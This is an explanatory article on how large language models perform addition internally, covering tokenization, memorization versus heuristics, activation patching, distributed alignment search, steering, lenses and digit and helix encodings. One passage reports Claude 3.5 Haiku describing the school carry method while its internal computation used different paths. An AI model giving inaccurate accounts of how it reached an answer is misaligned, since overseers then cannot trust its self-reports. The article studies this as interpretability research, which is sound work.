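# How large language models add: internally encoded operands, causal tests, and the effect of model size

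## What it means to compute a sum from encoded operands

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and repeatedly predicts the next small piece. Given "36 + 59 =", most current models continue with "95", and they can do so without writing out any steps. Nobody programmed them with a rule for addition. They learned whatever method they use from training on enormous amounts of text, and it is stored somewhere in billions of numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. They often use addition as a test case, partly because the answer is easy to check and partly because quite different methods can produce it.

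A model's explanation of how it added two numbers may not match how it actually added them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this sum to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, and then asked how it got the answer. The model described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But when they traced the computation inside the network, they found one path that computed the answer's approximate size and another that computed its last digit. This can happen because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums separately.

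An operand is one of the numbers being added, such as 36 or 59 in 36 + 59. An encoded operand is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) from which an observer can recover the operand's value. A model computes a sum from encoded operands when it uses two such patterns to produce the answer. The obvious alternative is that it retrieves a memorized answer, 95, for 36 + 59.

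### What happens before the answer appears

These models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, symbols or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, or weights, splits "36 + 59 =" into four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The network replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the four vectors through 32 layers.

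A layer adds to these vectors and leaves what was there in place. In the notation of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the update at position *i* in layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the vector, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. The running total *h* is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it.

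Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and it moves it only from earlier positions to later ones. The position of 36 therefore receives nothing from 59, which comes later. The position of the equals sign can receive information from both numbers, and it has to get that information through attention because its initial vector represents only the equals sign. The MLP then transforms the vector at that position, using no information from other positions. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at the equals sign into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and 95 gets the highest score if the model adds correctly. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

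A longer answer takes one pass per token, and the model produces the leading digits first, even though they can depend on carries from the right. A model can also write a chain of thought, with intermediate steps such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", before it answers. Later passes can read these steps, so no single pass has to compute the whole sum. The model can also use a calculator, which is usually an outside program, though *IGC* (2025) describes one built into Llama 3.1 8B. All of these methods can produce a correct 95, but a correct answer from a calculator is not evidence that the network's own layers can add. Interpretability experiments on addition therefore usually require the model to answer immediately after the equals sign.

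### How tokenizers cut up numbers

A number enters the network as a symbol that doesn't encode its value. As Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, nothing in the input marks 153 as one less than 154. The model has to learn this from how the two tokens occur in text. The same digits can also be a quantity in one sentence and a telephone code in another, as with 911. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar pairs of integers are. The ratings reflected a mixture of numerical distance and spelling distance, by which 100 and 200 are close because they differ in one character.

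Tokenizers also split numbers differently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists the schemes of the main models up to that date. GPT-3's tokenizer built its vocabulary from frequent character strings, so 710 could have its own token while 711 had none. The first two Llama generations used one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830|208|0. Cutting from the right would give 8|302|080, where the last token always covers units to hundreds, the one before it covers thousands to hundred thousands, and so on. When the cuts start from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the number, which makes long sums harder. Llama 3 also cuts from the left, but some newer models cut from the right, including the one described in the *Arcee Trinity Large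 Technical Report* (2026).

Researchers who look inside models mostly use small numbers to avoid the problem of numbers that span several tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands from 0 to 99 because each operand and each answer is then a single token in all three of their models. This keeps the experiments clean but limits what they show. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concede in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that an analysis like theirs might give different results for models that read one digit at a time.

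### Three routes to 95

The simplest way a model could answer an addition problem is by recall. If its training text contained "36 + 59 = 95", perhaps many times, the network could have stored the pair with its answer and could now retrieve 95 without doing any arithmetic.

The network may instead hold many partial rules, each of which excludes most answers but isn't enough alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths fit this description, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" together leave only 95. Nikankin and colleagues argue for a much larger collection of rules, which they call a bag of heuristics. For example, one neuron (a single unit of an MLP) in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On "226 – 68 =", it slightly raises the scores of 158 and all its neighbours. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that also contain 158, and these increases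 add up.

Alternatively, the network encodes both operands in some regular format and runs one procedure on them that works for any pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one such procedure, the "Clock", which can be pictured as a dial. If the dial has ten marks, 36 sits six tenths of the way round and 59 sits nine tenths. Adding the two angles gives one full turn plus five tenths, so the sum ends in 5. On a dial with a hundred marks, the same addition gives 95.

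| | Pairs absent from training | Errors | Editing one operand inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Near chance | Most common on rare pairs, with no arithmetic pattern | Gives the new sum only if the model has stored the new pair |
| Partial shortcuts | Mostly right, where the shortcuts cover the pair | One property wrong and the rest right, such as 85 or 105 for 95 | Changes the properties that depend on the edited part |
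| General procedure | As good as on familiar pairs | Rare, or a regular slip such as a missed carry | Gives the new sum for any pair |

A lookup table scores about as well as chance on sums it has not stored. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes such a table as a control, for a version of addition that wraps round so that only 113 answers exist. The table stored 3,830 pairs and got 79 of the other 8,939 right, or 0.884%, which is what random guessing among 113 answers would give. Researchers who train a small model from scratch can run this test properly by holding back some of the pairs. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) held back a quarter of its 16,384 pairs and added a control with random answers, which a model could only memorize.

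The test is much harder to run cleanly on a large language model, because the training text is vast and nobody chose which sums went into it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, describes a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions. The search found 17 of them, or 0.8%, while the model answered 80.2% correctly. This is evidence against recall, though the search covered only two layouts ("a + b =" and "a plus b") and would have missed the same sum in a column of figures or with the operands reversed.

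Errors offer a second line of evidence. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models do markedly better on numbers that are frequent in their training data. Recall would explain this, but a model might also encode a number more cleanly when it has met it more often. GPT-3's mistakes often looked like a forgotten carry, unlike what we would expect from a lookup. Singh and Strouse found that when the answer had more digits than either operand, GPT-3.5 usually got it wrong, and in nearly all of those wrong answers the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. They read this as a sign of a flawed underlying algorithm. The pattern is evidence against loose matching to remembered sums, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a flawed general procedure or a set of shortcuts that misses some cases.

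In an intervention, a researcher overwrites part of the model's activations and observes the answer. How well this distinguishes a general addition procedure from a memorized table depends a good deal on what the researcher overwrites. Suppose the model is adding 36 and 59, and replacing its encoding of 36 with its encoding of 46 changes the answer to 105. A general procedure would produce that answer, but so would a table containing 46 + 59, and a table of small sums very likely contains it. Editing only part of an encoding, or using a pair of operands the model can't have seen, distinguishes the two hypotheses better.

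### How many sums there are

Operands from 0 to 99 give 10,000 pairs, or 5,050 if order doesn't matter. A model with billions of parameters could memorize the sums of all these pairs, and sums this small do appear in written text. High accuracy on two-digit addition is therefore weak evidence that a model does more than recall memorized answers. Each digit added to both operands multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so operands of up to six digits give a trillion pairs.

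*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) tested open models on one- to six-digit addition, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B got 97.29% right. The model can't be recalling whole sums, because a table of every such sum would have to store 125 answers per parameter, and the training text would have had to contain them all. Short sums raise the average, but on an even mix of lengths, a table that stopped at three digits would still get only about half right.

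Storing sums of short chunks of digits is much more plausible than storing every whole sum. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) points out that three-digit tokens, if they line up from the right, turn ordinary addition into addition in base 1,000. For example, 44505 + 9416 = 53921 becomes 44|505 + 9|416 = 53|921. A model could then add using a million stored chunk sums and some way of handling carries, or only a hundred stored sums if the tokens were single digits.

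Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use recall within a shortcut, which is itself one part of a larger computation. In the path that determines the last digit, Lindsey and colleagues found components that act as a lookup table. For example, they map a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a number ending in 5. Shortcuts are also hard to separate from a procedure. The Clock's ten-mark dial gives only the last digit, much as Haiku's last-digit path does, and a set of dials that each determine one property of the answer could be described as a small bag of heuristics. The three hypotheses can all be true of one model, or even of one sum, so the useful question is how much each mechanism contributes to the answer, and on which sums.

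### Operands that are not on the page

The prompt "36 + 59 =" states both operands, but in many sums the model must first work out at least one of them. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked models for "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon". The model must recall 74 and 6 before it can add them. Without any written working, DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, got 21% of such questions right. It got 54% when the prompt stated one number and it had to recall only the other. In other sums the model must calculate an operand, as when the question defines one variable in terms of another. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model learned to add numbers written in the sum before it learned to add numbers it had to look up through a variable.

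Evidence that a model encodes an operand internally is stronger when the prompt doesn't state the number. Each number token has its own vector, so finding 36 at the position of the token 36 shows little. Finding 74, the atomic number of tungsten, in the activations when the prompt mentions only tungsten shows more, because the model must have derived the number itself.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a recalled operand takes part in a sum. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, although the journal's founding date isn't in the text. The 6-plus-9 component that is active on 36 + 59 is also active here. When the researchers swapped it for the 9-plus-9 component, the predicted year changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the component handles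 last digits wherever the numbers come from.

### Four questions

Whether a model computes a sum from encoded operands is too broad a question for a single test. It splits into four narrower questions, and a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next.

1. Does the model encode the operand? Researchers usually check with a probe, a small model they train to read a quantity from the activations.
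2. Does the model use that encoding? Information can sit in the residual stream without affecting the answer, so this one takes an intervention.
3. Does the model combine the operands in a systematic way, the same for pairs it has met and pairs it hasn't? Having the operands is no guarantee. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two atomic numbers wrong, Brauer and colleagues could still read both numbers from its activations, but their total was missing.
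4. Does any of this change with model size? A larger network has room for a better procedure and also for a bigger table, so a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show which of them grew.

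## How to test whether a model uses an encoded operand

A probe can read an operand that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to how researchers train probes. They record the activations of an already trained model and train the probe on them, without using the model's answers.

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training examples. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who retrain the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorize. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, tend to have higher selectivity than more complex probes. But if the vector at the equals sign encodes the size of each operand along its own direction, even a linear probe trained to predict the total can succeed by adding the two operands itself, whether or not the model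 has added them yet.

Removing or altering the encoded information is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes. They found that properties probes could read easily often mattered little to the model's performance. Giulianelli and colleagues found that information about subject–verb agreement did matter, because using a probe to adjust activations improved the model's performance on examples designed to test agreement. Probing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

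### Patching one operand

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Take "23 + 45 =" as the base prompt and "31 + 52 =" as the source prompt, and patch only the first operand:

1. Run the source prompt and save the activations that supposedly encode 31.
2. Run the base prompt, but overwrite the matching activations, at the same layer and position, with the saved ones.
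3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

If the model uses the encoded operand, it should now add 31 and 45.

| Output | Equal to | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 31 + 45 | The model uses the encoded operand |
| 83 | 31 + 52 | The patch carried over the source prompt's answer |
| 68 | 23 + 45 | The patch had no effect |
| 75 | 23 + 52 | The patch carried the second operand instead |
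| 66 or 78 | 21 + 45 or 33 + 45 | Only the last digit, or only the tens digit, changed |

If the source prompt were "31 + 45 =", a copied answer would also be 76, so the experiment couldn't distinguish copying from computing a new sum.

The choice of position also matters. The vector at the position of 31 contains nothing about 52, which comes later, so a patch there can't carry over the sum 83. In the earliest layers, replacing that whole vector is nearly the same as typing 31 into the prompt. In late layers, the model may already have moved 23 to the position of the equals sign, so the output stays at 68 even though the model used the operand. The layer where the effect disappears therefore roughly shows when the model moved the number.

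The position of the equals sign is more interesting, because the model has to combine the two operands before the answer appears there. But the vector at that position can contain both operands and their total, so replacing all of it would probably make the model answer 83. Researchers therefore replace only part of it.

### Patching part of a vector

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the partial patch as

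$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

Here *h_o* is the residual stream vector in the base run (o for original), and *h_c* is the vector at the same layer and position in the source run (c for counterfactual). Both contain *d* numbers. *R* is a *d* × *k* matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one, which span the subspace that the researcher wants to replace. *Rᵀ* is *R* with rows and columns exchanged, so *Rᵀh_c* and *Rᵀh_o* are the coordinates of each vector in that subspace. The bracket is the difference between these coordinates, and multiplying it by *R* converts it into a vector of *d* numbers. Adding that vector to *h_o* gives *h*, which replaces *h_o* for the rest of the model's computation.

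The patched vector matches the source run along the chosen directions and the base run everywhere else. For example, in two dimensions, if the base vector *h_o* is (2, 7), the source vector *h_c* is (5, 1) and *R* selects the first coordinate, then the patched vector *h* is (5, 7). If *R* covers exactly the directions that encode the first operand, the patched vector in the addition example encodes 31 and 45.

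Researchers repeat the patch over many pairs of prompts and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer predicted by a stated causal hypothesis:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{*}\right]$$

*N* is the number of patches, *ŷᵢ* is the model's output after patch *i*, and *yᵢ\** is the predicted output, here the source's first operand plus the base's second. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines a perfect score as one where every possible intervention has the same effect in the hypothesis and in the network. Nobody tests every possible intervention, so a score covers only the pairs in the experiment. For example, an IIA of 100% on sums without carries wouldn't be evidence of how the model handles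 carries.

### Learning which part to patch

Someone still has to find *R*. The usual method is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The researcher first writes down a causal hypothesis, such as "the answer is the first operand plus the second". DAS then starts from some *R*, applies the patch, and checks how much probability the model gives to the predicted answer, 76. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to raise that probability across many pairs of prompts, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In symbols, it minimizes

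$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(y_i^{*} \mid o_i, h_i\right)$$

where *oᵢ* is the base prompt and *hᵢ* the patched vector. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that DAS didn't train on.

The experimenter chooses the number of directions, *k*. Feucht and colleagues tried values up to 16 for addition and kept the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace along with its directions.

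More than one description can fit a perfect DAS result. The original method found a subspace that perfectly matched "does one word entail the other?", but further tests showed that it encoded the identities of the two words. Likewise, a subspace that seems to contain a sum might contain two operands that the model has not yet added.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes information without putting anything specific in its place. A researcher can set the coordinates in the subspace to zero, which gives *h = h_o − RRᵀh_o*, or set them to their average over many prompts. If the model then fails at sums it used to get right, it needed something in that subspace. This is weaker evidence than a patch that produces 76, because a wrong answer doesn't show what the model lost. Any edit that is damaging enough would also produce wrong answers, so the researcher should remove random subspaces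 of the same size for comparison.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations:

$$h = h_o + \alpha v$$

The number *α* sets the steering strength. The vector *v* is often a difference of averages, here the average activation over prompts that start with 31 minus the average over prompts that start with 23. With *α* = 1, steering moves a typical activation for 23 to a typical activation for 31, and the predicted output is again 76. Steering is convenient because it needs no particular source prompt.

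### Transplanting the cache

In each layer, attention computes two more vectors from the residual stream at every position. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to this one, and the value is what they receive from it. Attention at position *t* adds up

$$\sum_{i \le t} w_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad w_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the key and value at position *i*, *q_t* is a query vector computed at position *t*, and *d_k* is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Models save keys and values in a cache, so that they don't have to recompute them for every new token.

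A key-value cache transplant replaces some of these saved entries with entries from another run. In the example, the researcher would process "23 + 45", replace the keys and values at the position of 23 in every layer with those saved at the position of 31, and only then process the equals sign. An output of 76 means that the equals sign gets the first operand from that position. An output of 68 is harder to interpret, because the position of 45 comes after 23 and may already hold a copy of it. Similarly, the position of 52 may already hold the sum of 31 and 52, so transplanting its entries as well could bring over 83. The method suits experiments on filler tokens (content-free tokens, such as dots, between a question and its answer) because it tests what a position passes on to later ones.

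### Two ways to read a vector as words

The logit lens takes an intermediate activation and applies the model's output step to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here *h_ℓ* is the residual stream after layer *ℓ*, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and *W_U* is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token. For the prompt "23 + 45 =", the lens might rank 68 highest from some layer onward. The lens needs no training or labels, but it assumes that early layers encode a token the same way the last layer does.

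The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, drops that assumption by first translating the activation with a matrix *J_ℓ*:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer *ℓ* and position *t* shifts the final vector at the same or a later position *t′*. 𝔼 averages this over positions and a thousand ordinary texts. If *J_ℓ* were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the method would be the same as the logit lens. The output is a ranked list of the tokens that an activation makes the model likely to produce, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done",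 which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The Jacobian lens can identify only single tokens, so it can't identify a four-digit operand in a model whose tokens stop at three digits. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. And because *J_ℓ* averages over many texts, a reading of 23 doesn't show that the model's answer to this particular sum depends on 23. To test that, a researcher can use the lens directions for two tokens, say 23 and 31, swap the activation's coordinates along them, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether the answer changes from 68 to 76.

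### When the patch already contains the answer

A patch at the equals sign may transfer a finished total, in which case the model outputs 83. Researchers should count those outputs separately, because an IIA of 40% means something different when the other 60% are copied answers than when they are unchanged ones. They can also fit separate subspaces for the operand and the answer at every layer, to see where the operand subspace stops working and the answer subspace starts. Feucht and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B. They also patched sums into questions about months, and the model named a month, whereas a copied answer would have been a number.

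Steering has a version of this problem that can't be detected from the output. Prompts that start with 31 have totals that average 8 higher than those of prompts that start with 23. If the model encodes the size of the total along a line, the difference between the two groups' average activations at the equals sign includes an increase of 8 in the total. Adding this difference then moves the answer from 68 to 76 without the model redoing the addition. To avoid this, the researcher can steer at the position of the first operand, where the model can't yet have computed the total.

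### Activations that no prompt would produce

Causal tests assume that the model could plausibly produce the edited activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common methods, including difference-of-averages patching and DAS, and found that all of them moved activations away from their normal distribution. Part of the reason is geometric. If normal activations fill a disc of radius *r*, copying the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) into (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and outside the disc. Patching only one of the two coordinates of a number encoded on a dial would have a similar effect.

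An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range does no harm if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a problem if it activates a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Steering carries this risk because researchers often increase the scaling factor *α* until they see an effect. Feucht and colleagues needed a factor of 10 in one steering experiment, and took this as a sign that the features they steered may not fully override later computation. The basic controls are to report the effect at normal strength and to add random vectors of the same length.

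A distance check is a tempting addition. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

between a patched activation *a* and the average *μ* of normal activations, taking their spread *Σ* into account. It flags anything above 2. As written, that threshold looks far too low, because *D²* averages *d* for ordinary Gaussian data in *d* dimensions.

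There is also good evidence that distance from normal activations is the wrong thing to measure. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. The interventions that relied on the hidden pathways tended to lie closer to normal activations than the successful ones that didn't. Mahalanobis distance did well in some settings and badly in others.

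Another way to check whether an intervention works through abnormal activity is to rerun the patched model while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it shows in normal runs that give the same answer. If the patched model's answer changes under this constraint, the intervention probably worked through abnormal activity. The test was good at finding pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, and nobody has a dependable test for that case yet.

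### Effects that the search creates

DAS searches for any subspace that produces the predicted answer, so it may find one that the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network that copies its input *x*. The network computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

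With 23 as the base input and 31 as the source, patching along the direction halfway between the first two values changes the hidden values from (23, 0, 23) to (27, 4, 23), and the output becomes 2 × 4 + 23 = 31. The third value still holds 23. The patch produces 31 by using variation in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. Judged by the output alone, the patch would wrongly appear to have found where the network encodes its input.

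Makelov and colleagues propose a control for patches inside an MLP. The MLP's last step is a matrix that maps many directions to zero, and in GPT-2 small these make up at least three quarters of the space. The researcher removes the part of the patch that lies in those directions and reruns the test. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the part that cannot affect the MLP's output. A second control is to patch the whole component, which should also produce the effect if the component carries the information.

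They applied both controls to GPT-2 small on sentences where it must choose between two names. Patching along a direction that DAS found in one MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. This fell to 13.5% when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream did much better, changing 74.8% of answers, and 63.1% with its disconnected part removed.

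Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that the first control also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, the third value carries the input, but applying the control to it leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output reaches 24.6 instead of 31. That calculation doesn't rescale the trimmed direction to length one, as the patch formula requires. Rescaling it gives 31, but then the misleading direction also passes the control. The toy network is too small for this control to distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one.

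Wu and colleagues' other objection seems stronger. The disputed MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that moving half of the preference is substantial when several components contribute to it. For addition, the stricter standard of requiring the answer itself to change makes more sense, since the hypothesis predicts an exact new sum.

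Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that the worry is justified, at least when a shortcut is available. On the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of DAS's successes went through the planted pathways, excluding the kind that kept every neuron in range. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, with only a few successes lost. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. That is reassuring, but the same test missed almost all of the planted pathways that stayed in range. None of these tasks was addition. A dormant direction could also feed into a model's real addition mechanism. A patch that gives 76 would then be misleading about where the model encodes the operand, but not about whether it adds.

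The form of *R* matters too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. DAS avoids this by allowing only linear subspaces, so its results depend on the assumption that models encode information linearly. Even then, a model must match a proposed algorithm to implement it, but a match doesn't guarantee that it does, as Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Testing on operands that DAS never trained on and running DAS on rival hypotheses make an accidental match less likely.

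### When other components compensate

An ablation can also miss an operand that the model uses. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found later components that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher ablates an earlier one. If this happened when a researcher ablated 23, the model would still answer 68. A second copy of 23 at another position would have the same effect.

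One control is to ablate the suspected backups at the same time, or to hold them at their values from the normal run. Freezing every later component would also block the encoded operand's own effect, which reaches the answer only through the later components that do the adding. Patching all the known copies of 23 with 31 is a better control, because an output of 76 can't come from a backup that restored the original number. Liu and Chen warn that their own downstream test has a related weakness, because forcing neurons into range can itself trigger compensation and make an intervention look more dependent on abnormal activity than it was.

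## How models encode the numbers to be added

Before researchers can patch an operand, they need some idea of how the model encodes it. A model might place numbers along a line in order of size, store their digits separately, or represent each number as a set of positions on circles, as in the "Clock" procedure for addition. Studies have found evidence for all three encodings, sometimes in the same model, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of probe.

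### Value along a line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for a single direction that encodes a number's size. They gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B addition problems whose operands had 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes on the residual stream at each operand's last digit. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each operand because the operands covered such a wide range.

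The predictions correlated strongly with the true values in every layer, but fewer than half of them came within 1% of the right number. Both can be true because log₂ *x* runs from about 3 to 33 for numbers of 2 to 10 digits, so a probe that explained 99.8% of the variation in it could still be off by 30% on a typical number. Such a probe could tell thousands from millions, but its estimates would be too inaccurate for addition.

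Probes with an extra layer did no better than linear probes, which Zhu and colleagues took as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both kinds of probe were trained to predict logarithms. Changing the last digit of a ten-digit number by one changes its logarithm by about a billionth, so reading that digit would barely improve a probe's predictions. If the model encoded the digit precisely somewhere else, neither kind of probe would have found it.

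The patching experiment fits a separate encoding of each digit better than an encoding of the number's value along a line. Mistral 7B reads one digit per token, and at the position of the 7 in 5678 a probe should read the value so far, 567. But when that position was patched from a run with 9999, the model answered 5678 + 1234 with 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the one digit had changed. Probes could also read an operand at every later position, although patching the words there had almost no effect on the answer.

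In another experiment, steering the model along the direction of a probe for its answer made the answer larger in 73% of cases at best. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the result shows that the model uses a rough encoding of the answer's size. It doesn't show that the model adds operands encoded this way, because the probe was for the answer.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit. The target for a digit *t* in base *b* was a point on a circle:

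$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right]$$

The probe maps an activation linearly to a point in the plane, and the angle of that point gives the digit. In base 10, the digits are spaced 36° apart around a circle, with 9 next to 0.

Probes trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on another 200 recovered every base-10 digit of 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases they rarely got above 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better. The other bases are a useful control, because a probe flexible enough to fit anything would also have succeeded in base 7. The Llama result is more surprising, because its tokenizer gives every number up to 999 a single token, so the model never receives the digits of 375 separately.

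To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This adds 5 to the digit without carrying, so editing the tens digit changes the 7 to a 2 and the answer should be 325. The model gave exactly the predicted number 10% of the time when they edited the tens digit, and 15% when they edited the units or hundreds digit. About half of the answers met a looser standard that roughly allowed the edited digit to be off by one. Editing along a linear value direction produced the exact predicted number less than 1% of the time.

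The circles therefore affect the answer, but 10–15% is low for an edit meant to rewrite the digit. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have a second encoding of the number, or may have moved some of the information to other positions by layer 3, where they made the edit.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the line and the circles. They ran GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its activations after the first layer. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern into repeating waves, and the strongest short waves here had periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also varied roughly along a line from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100. They proposed that the encoding of a number *a* is

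$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

with periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *B(a)* contains nine numbers, and the matrix *C*, which linear regression fits to the activations, places them in the residual stream. With a single period, the curve is an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving forward along a line. With four periods, four circles share the same line.

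For example, the encoding of 17 consists of the number 17 itself and these positions:

| Period | Position of 17 | Angle | Cosine and sine | Distance from 17 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00, 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48, 0.88 | 0.06 |

The last column gives the distance between neighbouring numbers on a circle of radius 1, which is 2 sin(π/*T*). On the circle of period 100, an error of 0.1 could move 17 to roughly where 15 or 19 should be. The same error on the circle of period 10 would leave 17 much closer to position 7 than to any other. With 2,000 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 0.003 apart, and Levy and Geva's probe for such a circle got less than 1% of numbers right.

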